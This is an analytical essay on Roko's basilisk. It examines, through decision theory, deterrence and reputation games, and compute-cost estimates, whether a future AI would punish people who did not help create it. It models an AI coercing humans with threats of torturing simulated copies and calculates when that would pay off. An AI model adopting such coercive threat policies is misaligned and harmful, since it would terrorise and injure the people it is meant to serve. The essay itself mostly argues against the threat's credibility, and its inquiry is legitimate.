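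### Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that failed

So far, a defender of the basilisk can reply that if it would have been rational for the AI to make the threat, it must be rational to carry it out. Philosophers argued about this at length during the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence seemed to require countries to intend retaliation that would be pointless and terrible.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out the human race. He argues that the nation could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though acting on it would be wrong.

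He then argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form this intention. Such an agent knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came, and it can't intend to do something while knowing this. It could hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Failing that, it would have to corrupt itself, for instance through re-education, until it became an agent that would retaliate.

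If Kavka is right, a benevolent AI that thinks the punishment would be wrong cannot intend it unless somebody has first made the AI morally worse. The AI also has less reason to retaliate than his nation does. The nation's retaliation would at least punish the leaders who ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but a donor who kept her money poses no such danger. The AI also has no spies to worry about. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comment on LessWrong that a blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe the threat without the AI having to carry it out. Unless the donor can predict the AI very accurately, what it eventually does will not affect what she believes.

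Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, raises the same problem without any moral complications. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day and do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account before you are due to drink. You know now that by then drinking would only make you ill. Kavka therefore thought that a rational person could not form the intention and would not get the money.

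The AI is in a similar position to someone holding the glass the next day, or a slightly worse one, because that person was at least around at midnight to form an intention.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka about cases like this. In 1984, he argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. This is the most useful position in the debate for a defender of the basilisk. On his view, if the AI's best policy would have been to threaten potential donors, it should now punish the ones who refused, even though the punishment does no good.

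David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and that one can be right while the other is wrong. One could consistently say that the AI should have committed itself to punishing people, if it had been able to, and that it should not punish anyone now. Lewis also considered the idea that giving yourself an intention requires giving yourself some desire to act on it, which would make acting on it rational. He thought it would be rational only in a minimal sense, since that desire might conflict with everything else you want.

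Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his defence. He still thought that a rational person sometimes does things that no longer benefit them. If your neighbour will help with your harvest this week only because you have sincerely promised to help with theirs later, you should keep the promise, even if you are about to move away and will never see them again. But he now thought that you should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made one.

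Drinking the toxin passes this test, because $1 million and a day's illness is better than neither, so Gauthier would drink it. Carrying out a threat that has already failed normally doesn't pass. In the donor example, an AI that had never threatened anyone would get 0 from a donor who refused, while an AI that threatened her, failed to persuade her and then punished her would get −1. By Gauthier's test, the AI should spare her, and if she knows that it reasons this way, the threat is never credible.

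The toxin puzzle gives the basilisk less support than it seems to. Someone who drinks the toxin has already received the million for intending to drink it, whereas the AI is supposed to punish people in exactly the cases where its threat gained it nothing.

Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices might lose money in one price war but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. This exception seems to help the argument for the basilisk, since Roko's AI has many targets. Suppose it threatens 1,000 donors, gains 1,000 units from each one who gives because of the threat, and uses 1 unit to punish each one who doesn't. If only one gives, the AI gains 1,000 units and uses 999 on punishment, so the policy leaves it ahead by 1.

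The difficulty is that the AI never adopted the policy. Gauthier's test is about whether an act fits with what the agent itself has already done, such as giving a promise or starting to follow a rule. An AI that has just come into existence has done nothing for the punishment to fit with. Its defender would have to say that it is enough that the AI would have adopted the policy if it had been there to do so. That goes well beyond anything Gauthier argued in 1994, and it is roughly what a logical decision theory would have to supply. (He also ruled out sincere threats whose execution would cost the threatener more than the whole policy could gain, but punishing a donor at a cost of 1 is hardly in that category.)

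### Punishing people to be believed later

Lewis pointed out that the paradox disappears if retaliation serves a purpose, for example because the threatener has staked their reputation on it. An AI that follows CDT could then have a good reason to punish the donor, because other people are watching and the AI will want them to take its threats seriously.

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a problem with this kind of reasoning. A chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one after another. Each decides whether to enter the market, and if it does, the chain can either put up with it or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last market, the chain has nobody left to scare off, so it won't fight, and the last competitor enters. Since that is going to happen anyway, fighting in the second-to-last market achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies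 all the way back to the first. Every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Yet it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few competitors to scare off the others. Selten found this gap between the result and plausible behaviour disturbing, and suggested that explaining what people really do would require a theory of limited rationality.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a very small doubt is enough to reverse the result. In the paper's model, the competitors can't quite rule out that the chain is a "strong" type that prefers fighting to giving way. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because once it gives way, everyone learns that it is ordinary, and all the later competitors enter.

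The donor example has the same structure as their game, with refusing in place of entering and punishing in place of fighting. Suppose the AI already exists and asks 20 donors in turn for money, and each donor sees what happened to the earlier ones. At first, the donors think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI is vengeful, meaning that it likes punishing people and is certain to punish anyone who refuses. A donor will risk refusing only if she thinks the overall chance of punishment is 10% or less. If she refuses and the AI punishes her, the probability that it is vengeful rises at least tenfold by Bayes' rule, because a vengeful AI was certain to punish her and the overall chance was at most 10%. That probability can go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then to 1 in 10, and a third punishment would make the donors certain.

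In general, if the donors put the probability of a vengeful AI at $p$, and $n$ of them are left, including the one now deciding, she gives whenever

$$p > 0.1^{\,n}$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, this holds whenever at least four donors are left. The first 17 of the 20 give, so the AI collects 17,000 from them without punishing anyone. In Kreps and Wilson's case, where competitors have less to fear from a fight, the same 1 in 1,000 doubt keeps them out whenever more than ten stages remain.

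So a CDT agent may punish people to protect its reputation, even when punishing uses up resources. But the AI in this example exists while the donors are deciding, and they can watch it. Reputation would give an AI a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed only if others still had choices to make that mattered to the AI, could see the punishment, and would take it as evidence of how the AI would treat them.

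An AI that shared the world with powerful governments and rival AIs would have an audience of this kind, but punishing old donors might not impress them. In the chain-store game, the payoffs are the same every time, so a fight in one market is good evidence about the next. A government deciding whether to cut off the AI's electricity is in a very different position from a private citizen who once kept her savings. If an AI torments someone helpless when it loses only 1 by doing so, that is poor evidence that it would fight an equal when it would lose 1,000. According to Schelling, you can stake your reputation on a demand only if the audience will know both what you demanded and what happened. The AI made no demands of anyone in 2010. It would do better to threaten people who could hear it and then carry out those threats.

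The best answer to this is that the chain in Kreps and Wilson's game doesn't announce anything either, and its competitors draw conclusions from what it does. If enough people expected the AI to punish those who had not helped, sparing them might look like weakness even though the AI had never asked for help. But the expectation would have to be common among the governments or AIs that the AI wants to influence, and even on LessWrong few people worried about the basilisk.

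Punishment could also go badly for the AI if its rivals had reputations of their own. Kreps and Wilson analyse a second game, in which the chain store faces one competitor many times and neither knows how tough the other is. Both may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. An AI that tortured people to look tough might get a long conflict instead of obedience.

None of this helps Roko's original argument, because the AI in his post was a "singleton", a superintelligence with no rivals. It is like the chain store in its last market, where even Kreps and Wilson's ordinary monopolist gives way because there are no later competitors to convince. A singleton might expect to meet an alien civilisation one day, but its reputation would matter only if the aliens found out how it had treated its donors and cared about it. If it wanted to rule the people it still governed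 by fear, it could threaten to punish future disobedience, and it would have the power to carry out that threat without punishing anyone for what they did before it existed.

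## Decision theories on which the threat might still be carried out

An AI might have a reason to punish someone who has already refused to donate if it chooses between whole policies instead of judging each act by its effects. This is the best reply to the objection that punishment after the refusal is pointless, and it relies on the logical decision theories that Roko had in mind. The reply works if the person's choice depended on what the AI would do. If the person would have refused anyway, the policy leaves the AI worse off.

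### How an AI could come to favour punishment

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out one of these theories in detail. It compares an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. It makes no sense to imagine one answer changing while the other stays the same. Likewise, an agent that imagines acting differently should imagine that an accurate predictor would have made a different prediction.

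This leads to surprising advice when the agent already knows what the predictor did. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1 million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes. So does an agent that follows evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, because the agent can already see the million and an extra $1,000 is good news. An agent that follows functional decision theory leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy nearly always find the million, while agents who would take both boxes almost never do.

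Suppose Roko's AI reasons this way about the donor from the earlier example, who loses 10 by giving and 100 if the AI punishes her. The AI gains 1,000 from her gift and loses 1 by punishing her.

1. Before deciding, the donor works out what the AI will do to people who refuse. She gives only if it will punish them.
2. Because she works this out accurately, her prediction matches the AI's policy, whatever that policy is.
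3. If the policy is to punish, she foresees it and gives. The AI gets 1,000 and has nobody to punish.
4. If the policy is to spare people, she foresees that too and keeps her money. The AI gets 0.

The AI prefers 1,000 to 0, so it adopts the policy of punishing donors who refuse. It also has to follow through if a donor does refuse, since otherwise a donor who predicts accurately would have foreseen that it would back down.

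Her predictions don't have to be very good. Say that she predicts the AI's policy correctly with probability $q$, whichever policy it has. If the AI punishes people who refuse, it gets $1000q - (1-q)$ on average. If it spares them, it gets $1000(1-q)$, because she sometimes gives out of mistaken fear. Punishing is better for the AI when

$$q > \frac{1001}{2001} \approx 0.50025$$

So on these numbers, the AI has a reason to punish a donor even if she can predict it only slightly better than a coin toss. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses the basilisk because people can't predict a superintelligence perfectly.

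### What the donor would have to know

However, the calculation assumes that her choice depends on what the AI will really do. For other donors, the AI's results look quite different:

| Donor | AI punishes refusers | AI spares refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only if the AI will punish refusers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Gives whatever the AI will do | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuses whatever the AI will do | −1 | 0 |

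The AI gains from a policy of punishing only if some donors are like the one in the top row. Let $a$ be the probability that a donor gives if the AI's policy is to punish, and $b$ the probability that she gives if its policy is to spare. The AI does better by punishing when

$$1000a - (1-a) > 1000b$$

If few people would give either way, this means $a$ has to be about 0.1 percentage points higher than $b$. Even if many people are afraid of the AI, the difference could be smaller than this, because they might be just as afraid of an AI that was going to spare them.

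In the Alice and Bob example, Alice has read Bob's source code, so her choice can depend on what he will do. But the donors in 2010 had only a blog post about an AI that nobody had designed. In the 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that under his theory, agents need to know a lot about each other even to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when both want to. He thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed by a future AI even if they tried.

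Functional decision theory also distinguishes predictions from correlations. In a standard puzzle, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but Yudkowsky and Soares say people who enjoy smoking should smoke, because the lesion isn't predicting anyone's decision and will be there either way. A donor frightened by an argument on the internet is more like the lesion than the predictor, because her fear comes from the argument and her own temperament and would be the same whatever the AI later decided.

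*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* gives the best answer to Yudkowsky on this point. It argues that almost everything in a superintelligent mind is irrelevant to whether it would torture someone. The decision depends only on a short argument that people can follow, so a crude model of the AI is enough. If the argument is sound, both the person and the AI will see that it is.

However, the same post discusses other considerations that might change the AI's decision. The AI might worry that a friendlier superintelligence would take some of its resources in retaliation, or it might follow a norm, shared by many powerful agents, against making each other worse off. The author can't say how these considerations would turn out, but the AI would presumably have a view, so its decision depends on more than the short argument. The author also concedes that "yes, it would punish" and "no, it wouldn't"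 could both be self-confirming answers, and favours "yes" largely because so many people find the basilisk disturbing. Their reaction is evidence that they are afraid, but it isn't evidence that their fear depends on the AI's policy.

It is also unclear what it takes for two minds to run the same reasoning. In "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory" (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and none wherever ours does. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different algorithms if it means the same thing. MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs apart from how people interpret it. It is much harder to settle whether two systems run the same algorithm when they are a superintelligence and a person imagining it than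 when they are two calculators.

A weaker version of the reply is harder to dismiss. People are somewhat better than chance at telling good arguments from bad ones, so perhaps slightly more of them will find the argument for punishing convincing if it is good than if it is bad. On the numbers above, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would be enough to make punishing worthwhile. But the difference could easily go the other way. Roko foresaw the punishment and concluded that people should not build this kind of AI. If foreseeing it turns more people against the AI than it persuades to help, $a$ is lower than $b$, and the policy of punishing makes the AI less likely to exist. The figure of 0.1 points also depends on a made-up assumption that punishing someone costs the AI a thousandth of what a gift is worth.

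Some people who worry about the basilisk say they can't rule out having thought about it in enough detail to become a target. Their uncertainty doesn't give the AI a reason to punish them. The AI would have far more information than they do, and it could judge whether their choices had depended on its policy. Soares was reportedly asked whether a superintelligence could push the probability of its punishing such a person below 1 in $10^{24}$, and said flatly that it could. This seems overconfident, since nobody has a complete theory of how such an AI would reason, but the worry needs much more support than people's inability to rule it out.

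### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky pointed out that even if people's fears brought in money, the AI would rather bluff. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which you convince the other player that you will cooperate if and only if they do, and then defect once they have cooperated. For the AI, defecting means not torturing anyone.

For example, suppose 1,000 people have heard of the basilisk, 10 give because they are frightened, and the other 990 refuse. If the frightened people would have given regardless of what the AI was going to do, it gets 10,000 by sparing everyone and 9,010 by punishing everyone who refused. The AI would only have a reason to carry out the threat if donors could tell an AI that will punish refusal from one that is bluffing, and gave only to the first. They can't tell, because Roko's post contains the same words whichever of these AIs people eventually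 build.

By contrast, *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) claims that when AIs bargain without communicating, bluffing is impossible because many other agents observe an agent's thoughts and act on them. That is plausible for AIs that can read each other's code, but a human donor can't observe the AI's thoughts, so the AI could easily bluff her.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* offers a different argument against bluffing. If the AI can find a good reason to think through the punishment and then not carry it out, then the person who expected it to follow through was mistaken. This seems right, but it doesn't help the case for punishment, because a mistaken donor gives just as much money as any other.

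The post ends by arguing that someone who has already thought deeply about the basilisk should give in, since even a 0.1% chance of terrible enough torture outweighs everything else. But a person who gives in at any probability is the donor in the middle row of the table. The AI already has their help and gains nothing from being the kind of AI that follows through on the threat. Such a person would also be open to threats from every other AI they could imagine, including one that punishes people for helping the first.

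### Refusing to give in

Even if the donor could predict the AI, she might still refuse to give in. Yudkowsky recommended this in an angry 2010 comment on Roko's post, which LessWrong reproduces. He wrote that there was "an obvious equilibrium" in which you take part in all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. Refusing threats therefore doesn't require you to turn down offers. He also told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through.

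Refusing works because, as the bottom row of the table shows, the AI gets −1 by punishing a donor who will never give in and 0 by sparing her. If the AI knows she will never give in, the policy argument that seemed to favour punishment now favours sparing her. An AI that punished most refusers could still avoid losing 1 for each person it exempted because it knew it could never have persuaded them.

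Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more ordinary case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1 million of damage both to her and to her victim if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives the blackmail letter.

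An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can predict this, so she blackmails such agents. An agent that follows functional decision theory reasons that it will get blackmailed if it is the sort of agent that pays, and almost certainly won't if it is the sort that refuses. It therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

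The blackmailer may make mistakes. If she wrongly expects an agent to pay 0.09% of the time, agents who always refuse lose $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for agents who always pay, so refusing is still better. Above an error rate of 0.1%, paying is better. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which the agent should pay, but refusing would then lose only $110 on average, so this is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

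The same reasoning applies to the donor. Giving costs her 10. If she is the sort of person who refuses, she loses 100 only if the AI mistakenly treats her as someone the threat could have persuaded. She should refuse as long as the chance of this is below 10%. In general, if giving costs $c$ and the punishment does harm $H$, refusing is better when the AI's error rate is below

$$\frac{c}{H}$$

A serious weakness in the case for refusing is that the AI might mistakenly punish someone it could not have persuaded. If the punishment is a million times worse than giving, refusing is the better choice only when the AI makes this mistake less than once in a million cases. A superintelligence would probably be good at judging whom it could have persuaded, and it could study a person's whole life before using any resources on punishment. But the calculation assumes that people who give are safe,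 which nobody can guarantee, and that the AI would make the threat even if it expected most people to ignore it.

In mechanical blackmail, agents who follow CDT or evidential decision theory pay, while Yudkowsky's own theory protects the agents who accept it. This also contradicts a popular claim, made in a 2014 *Slate* article that LessWrong quotes, that the basilisk is no threat to people who don't accept the theories behind it. If anyone were vulnerable to a threat from a future AI, it would be someone who could predict the AI in detail and then treated its policy as a fixed fact about the world.

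Other philosophers think refusing in a case like this is irrational. In "On Functional Decision Theory" (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that you will be ruined unless you pay a blackmailer $1. He thinks you should obviously pay. People who never pay may be less likely to get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

In MacAskill's best-known counterexample, you have to take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. She left a note telling you so, and she makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because people with that policy almost always find no bomb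 in it and save $100. MacAskill thinks this is clearly wrong when you can see the bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory has odd results. They consider the charge that its agents are deluded because they act as though they control abstract functions and events in their own past. They reply that CDT has the same difficulty in a deterministic world, where an agent can take only one action but CDT still requires it to imagine taking others. This is a fair answer to the charge of delusion, but it doesn't make choosing the bomb any more attractive.

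These criticisms apply to the AI's reasons for punishing at least as much as to the donor's reasons for refusing. If you shouldn't burn to death because a policy would have been useful, then the AI shouldn't waste resources torturing people for that reason either. Someone who rejects functional decision theory loses this argument for refusing, but they also lose the argument that the AI would carry out the threat, so the original objection that punishment is pointless applies again.

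### Who commits first

A donor who always refuses can expect the AI to give up, but by the same reasoning, an AI that always punishes can expect donors to give in. Kokotajlo calls contests like this commitment races. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will therefore want to commit as early as possible, before they have thought very hard about what to commit to.

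If both sides commit without knowing about each other, neither backs down and both lose. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each decide to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, so when they meet years later they end up at war. Something similar could happen with the basilisk if the AI bound itself to punish everyone who refused before working out how many people would refuse despite the threat. It would then punish people even though doing so left it worse off.

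In Kokotajlo's account, the side that gives way is the one that learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of the dates. This favours the donor, because an AI can read about what she did, but she can't find out what it has committed to. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* turned this into general advice to resist such influence by not simulating the other side until you have made your own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

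Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to avoid commitment races. Soto is less sure, and thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting assumptions and fail to coordinate with each other (*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, 2024). If so, even a very intelligent AI might end up carrying out threats that do it no good. But this would be an accident of how it had committed itself, so donors wouldn't have much reason to expect punishment for refusing in particular.

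Another objection to refusing is that people can't reliably bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions having once resolved to be updateless, and later being glad that it wasn't really possible to commit to this. In mechanical blackmail, weakness of will would be a serious problem, because the victim has to hold out while a program counts down to the moment it ruins them. The donor's position is easier because she refuses by doing nothing, and once the AI exists, she can no longer change her mind about helping to create it. The people most likely to waver are those who are already anxious, and if they give in out of fear alone, the AI still gains nothing from carrying out the threat.

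Nobody has proved that sufficiently rational agents would ignore all blackmail. Yudkowsky admitted in the 2010 comment that he couldn't yet show it formally and said it should be obvious in the meantime. Part of the difficulty is that logical decision theories need an account of what would have happened if a given procedure had produced an output it can't in fact produce. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes attempts to make this precise and says that no fully satisfactory version exists. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk but was keeping them to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw. People who trust his judgement may find that reassuring, but others can't check arguments he hasn't published.

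### Whether an AI would reason this way

All of this matters only if the AI follows a logical decision theory. Agents that follow one do better in many of these puzzles, which may give a sufficiently intelligent AI a reason to adopt one whatever theory it started with. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI that began with CDT would move only partway toward one.

In their simplest example, a CDT agent is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent sees that any change it makes to itself will carry over to the copy, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. An agent that has already been copied sees its copy's behaviour as independent of its own, so it has no reason to change. In general, a CDT agent will modify itself to handle problems that begin in its future, but not problems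 that have already begun.

They show how costly this can be with a case they call retro-blackmail. A researcher who can predict AIs perfectly has the original source code of a wealthy AI. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and has time to rewrite itself to refuse. If it were an AI that would rewrite itself this way, the researcher would have seen this in the original code and not released the virus.

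A CDT agent does not rewrite itself. The researcher already has its code, so the agent concludes that nothing it does now can affect the prediction. If it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, rewriting itself would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from rewriting it.

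A CDT agent would not turn itself into Roko's AI, however intelligent it was, because donors made any predictions about it before it existed, and its choices cannot cause those predictions. Roko's AI therefore has to start out with a logical decision theory, either because its builders chose one or because its training happened to produce one.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disagrees, arguing that an AI that wanted to exist in as many possible worlds as it could would have a reason to adopt a policy of punishment. But a CDT agent doesn't think its present choices affect how many worlds contain it, so it would recognise this reason only if it had already accepted a logical decision theory.

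There is a little evidence about which decision theories current kinds of AI favour. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) asked language models two kinds of question. Questions with uncontroversial answers tested how well the models understood such problems, and questions on which decision theorists disagree tested which theory they favoured. Answers to the disputed questions differed considerably between models, but those of models that understood the problems better tended to lean towards evidential decision theory. These models are now long out of date.

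Even if later models have the same leaning, it wouldn't make them likely to act like the basilisk. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but it takes both boxes when it can see what is in them. An AI that knows a donor refused is in the second situation. Punishing her would be bad news worth −1, with no good news to offset it, so this AI would spare her, as a CDT agent would.

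## What the punishment would cost

People who say that an AI would not waste resources on punishment may mean that punishing donors would gain it nothing, so using any resources would be wasteful. They may instead mean that punishment might gain the AI something, but not enough to justify the resources used. To test this second objection, we have to assume that the AI follows a logical decision theory and that some donors' choices depend on its policy, and then compare what the AI would gain with the resources it would use.

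### When punishing would pay

A policy of punishing people who refuse is worth it to the AI if

$$\Delta p \times V > N\,(r + s)$$

$\Delta p$ is how much the threat raises the chance that someone creates the AI, and $V$ is how much the AI values existing, compared with what would have happened otherwise. $N$ is the number of people it has to punish, $r$ is the value of the resources it uses on each person, and $s$ is how bad each person's suffering is by the AI's values. $V$, $r$ and $s$ have to be in the same units, such as lives.

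$N$ includes only people who refuse despite the threat, so if everyone obeyed, $N$ would be zero and the AI would have no one to punish. If the threat only makes people build the same AI sooner, the left side becomes the value of the time saved. The term $s$ varies most between versions of the argument. It is zero for an AI that doesn't care about people, negative for one that enjoys hurting them, and possibly enormous for a benevolent one.

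The condition is a little too strict, because the AI only has to punish people if it comes to exist. If its chance of existing is 10% even with the threat, the expected cost is a tenth of the right-hand side.

### The computing cost

If the targets are dead, the AI needs to run copies of them, so $r$ depends on how much computing power a human mind takes. In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used estimates of $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second for a human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. Another uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set an upper limit. Carlsmith thinks $10^{15}$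 operations per second is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. But these figures are for performing tasks as well as a brain does, and a copy of a particular person may need more.

Newer estimates tend to be higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$, but only as a rough unit for comparing amounts of computing. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts its own model of the whole brain at up to $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ by one method and $6.2 \times 10^{18}$ by another. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy would need, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$.

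Bostrom also cites an estimate of $10^{42}$ operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Suppose that an AI with such a computer punishes a million copies, which is probably far more people than were donating to reduce existential risk in 2010. At $10^{17}$ operations per second each, they need $10^{23}$ in total, or $10^{-19}$ of the computer's capacity. The other estimates change this less than one might expect:

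| Operations per second for one copy | Where the figure comes from | Share of the computer used by a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith, probably enough | $10^{-21}$ |
| $10^{17}$ | Top of Bostrom's range | $10^{-19}$ |
| $10^{21}$ | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | $10^{-15}$ |
| $10^{30}$ | Top of the range in Zanichelli and colleagues | $10^{-6}$ |

Even on the last line, the AI would use only a millionth of its capacity. Making the punishment last longer doesn't strengthen the objection much either. On the second line, punishing all million copies for a billion years would take the whole machine about three milliseconds.

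Processing power may be the wrong thing to measure, since Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are now memory and the connections between processors. But *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that a brain holds about $10^{15}$ bytes, so a million copies would take $10^{21}$ bytes, around half a percent of all the world's data in 2024. That would be a tiny fraction of a planet-sized computer's memory.

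The objection is much stronger against an AI limited to present-day hardware. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses as needed instead of storing them all. That would probably not work for a copy of a particular person, whose memories depend on the details of their own synapses. LineShine peaks at about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. One copy running at $10^{17}$ operations per second would use nearly 4% of that, and a million copies would need about 37,000 such machines.

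An AI in this position would have more important uses for its computers, but the basilisk argument doesn't require it to punish anyone promptly. It could wait, provided that the records it needs survive. It also doesn't need to copy targets who are still alive, and even an ordinary government could easily imprison a few thousand people. So the amount of resources punishment requires is a weak objection to a threat from a very powerful AI, and only a temporary obstacle for a weaker one.

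### What else the AI could do with the resources

The usual objection is that even if the punishment used only a tiny share of a huge computer, that share would still be worth something. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the argument assumes, among other things, that the AI has no better use for its resources than torturing a simulation it made itself. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost.

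If running one person takes $10^{17}$ operations per second, the planet-sized computer could run $10^{25}$ people. Each copy that the AI tortures takes the place of someone who could have had a good life, so torturing a million copies means giving up a million good lives, which is a large loss to an AI that wants people to flourish.

However, the AI's existence is worth far more by the same measure. If $V$ is $10^{25}$ good lives and each punishment uses up the room for one of them, the million punishments pay for themselves, leaving the suffering aside, as long as

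$$\Delta p > \frac{10^6}{10^{25}} = 10^{-19}$$

A threat that raised the AI's chance of existing by one in a billion would exceed this threshold by a factor of ten billion. If the threat only made the AI arrive sooner, having the computer three milliseconds earlier would make up for the billion years of punishment.

Opportunity cost gives more support to the objection that punishment gains the AI nothing. An AI with open-ended goals always has another use for a computer, so if $\Delta p$ is zero, even the least valuable alternative is reason enough to spare everyone. This answers the defence that an AI with such vast resources would have idle capacity and, being indifferent between punishing and sparing people, might as well punish them. If the threat deters more people from building the AI than it persuades to help, $\Delta p$ is negative, and no amount of spare capacity will make punishment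 worthwhile.

### The suffering

A benevolent AI would also have to count the suffering of the people it punished. Roko answered on utilitarian grounds that the lives saved by the AI arriving earlier may outweigh the harm to the donors.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 donors refuse to give, and that giving as much as the AI wants would be as bad for each of them as losing a tenth of their life's value. If donors put the chance of punishment at Roko's 1 in 500, the punishment has to be 500 times as bad as giving to frighten anyone. Each punishment would then be as bad as losing 50 whole lives, and all of them together as bad as 50,000 deaths. Since 150,000 people die every day, the AI would have to arrive eight hours earlier to make up for this.

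If donors cared only a tenth as much about their copies as about themselves, the punishments would have to be ten times worse, and the AI would have to arrive more than three days earlier. A malicious or indifferent AI could threaten worse punishments and lose little more by doing so.

According to *Roko's basilisk*, the Singularity Institute used to claim that it saved eight lives for every dollar donated. At that rate, $6,250 in extra donations would justify torturing all 1,000 people. This seems more like a reason to distrust the claim than an argument for the torture.

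A utilitarian could accept Roko's answer if the lives saved outweighed the torture. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a large enough number of people each get a speck of dust in their eye, and someone who agrees with that can hardly object in principle to torturing 1,000 people to save 150,000. But a utilitarian would also count the fear that the threat causes in people who do give, and would prefer any less harmful way of getting the same help, including a bluff. Roko's answer also works only for a utilitarian AI that follows through on policies, since one that judged each act by its effects would find that the torture itself saved no lives.

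A rights theorist would object to the calculation itself. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even when violating one person's rights would prevent more violations elsewhere. On this view, no benefit is large enough to justify the suffering. Nozick left open whether rights still hold when violating them would avert a "catastrophic moral horror", and 150,000 deaths a day might qualify. But many rights theorists would add that people who keep some of their own income haven't violated anyone's rights, so the AI couldn't justly punish them. Even people who think the rich have a duty to give rarely think anyone should be tortured for giving too little.

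It is harder to say what an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do, but Yudkowsky's proposal gives some reason to expect it to spare the donors. The AI was supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and Yudkowsky wanted objectors to be able to block an action more easily than supporters could bring it about. The donors are among those people, and they would presumably object to being tortured, as would anyone who cared about them.

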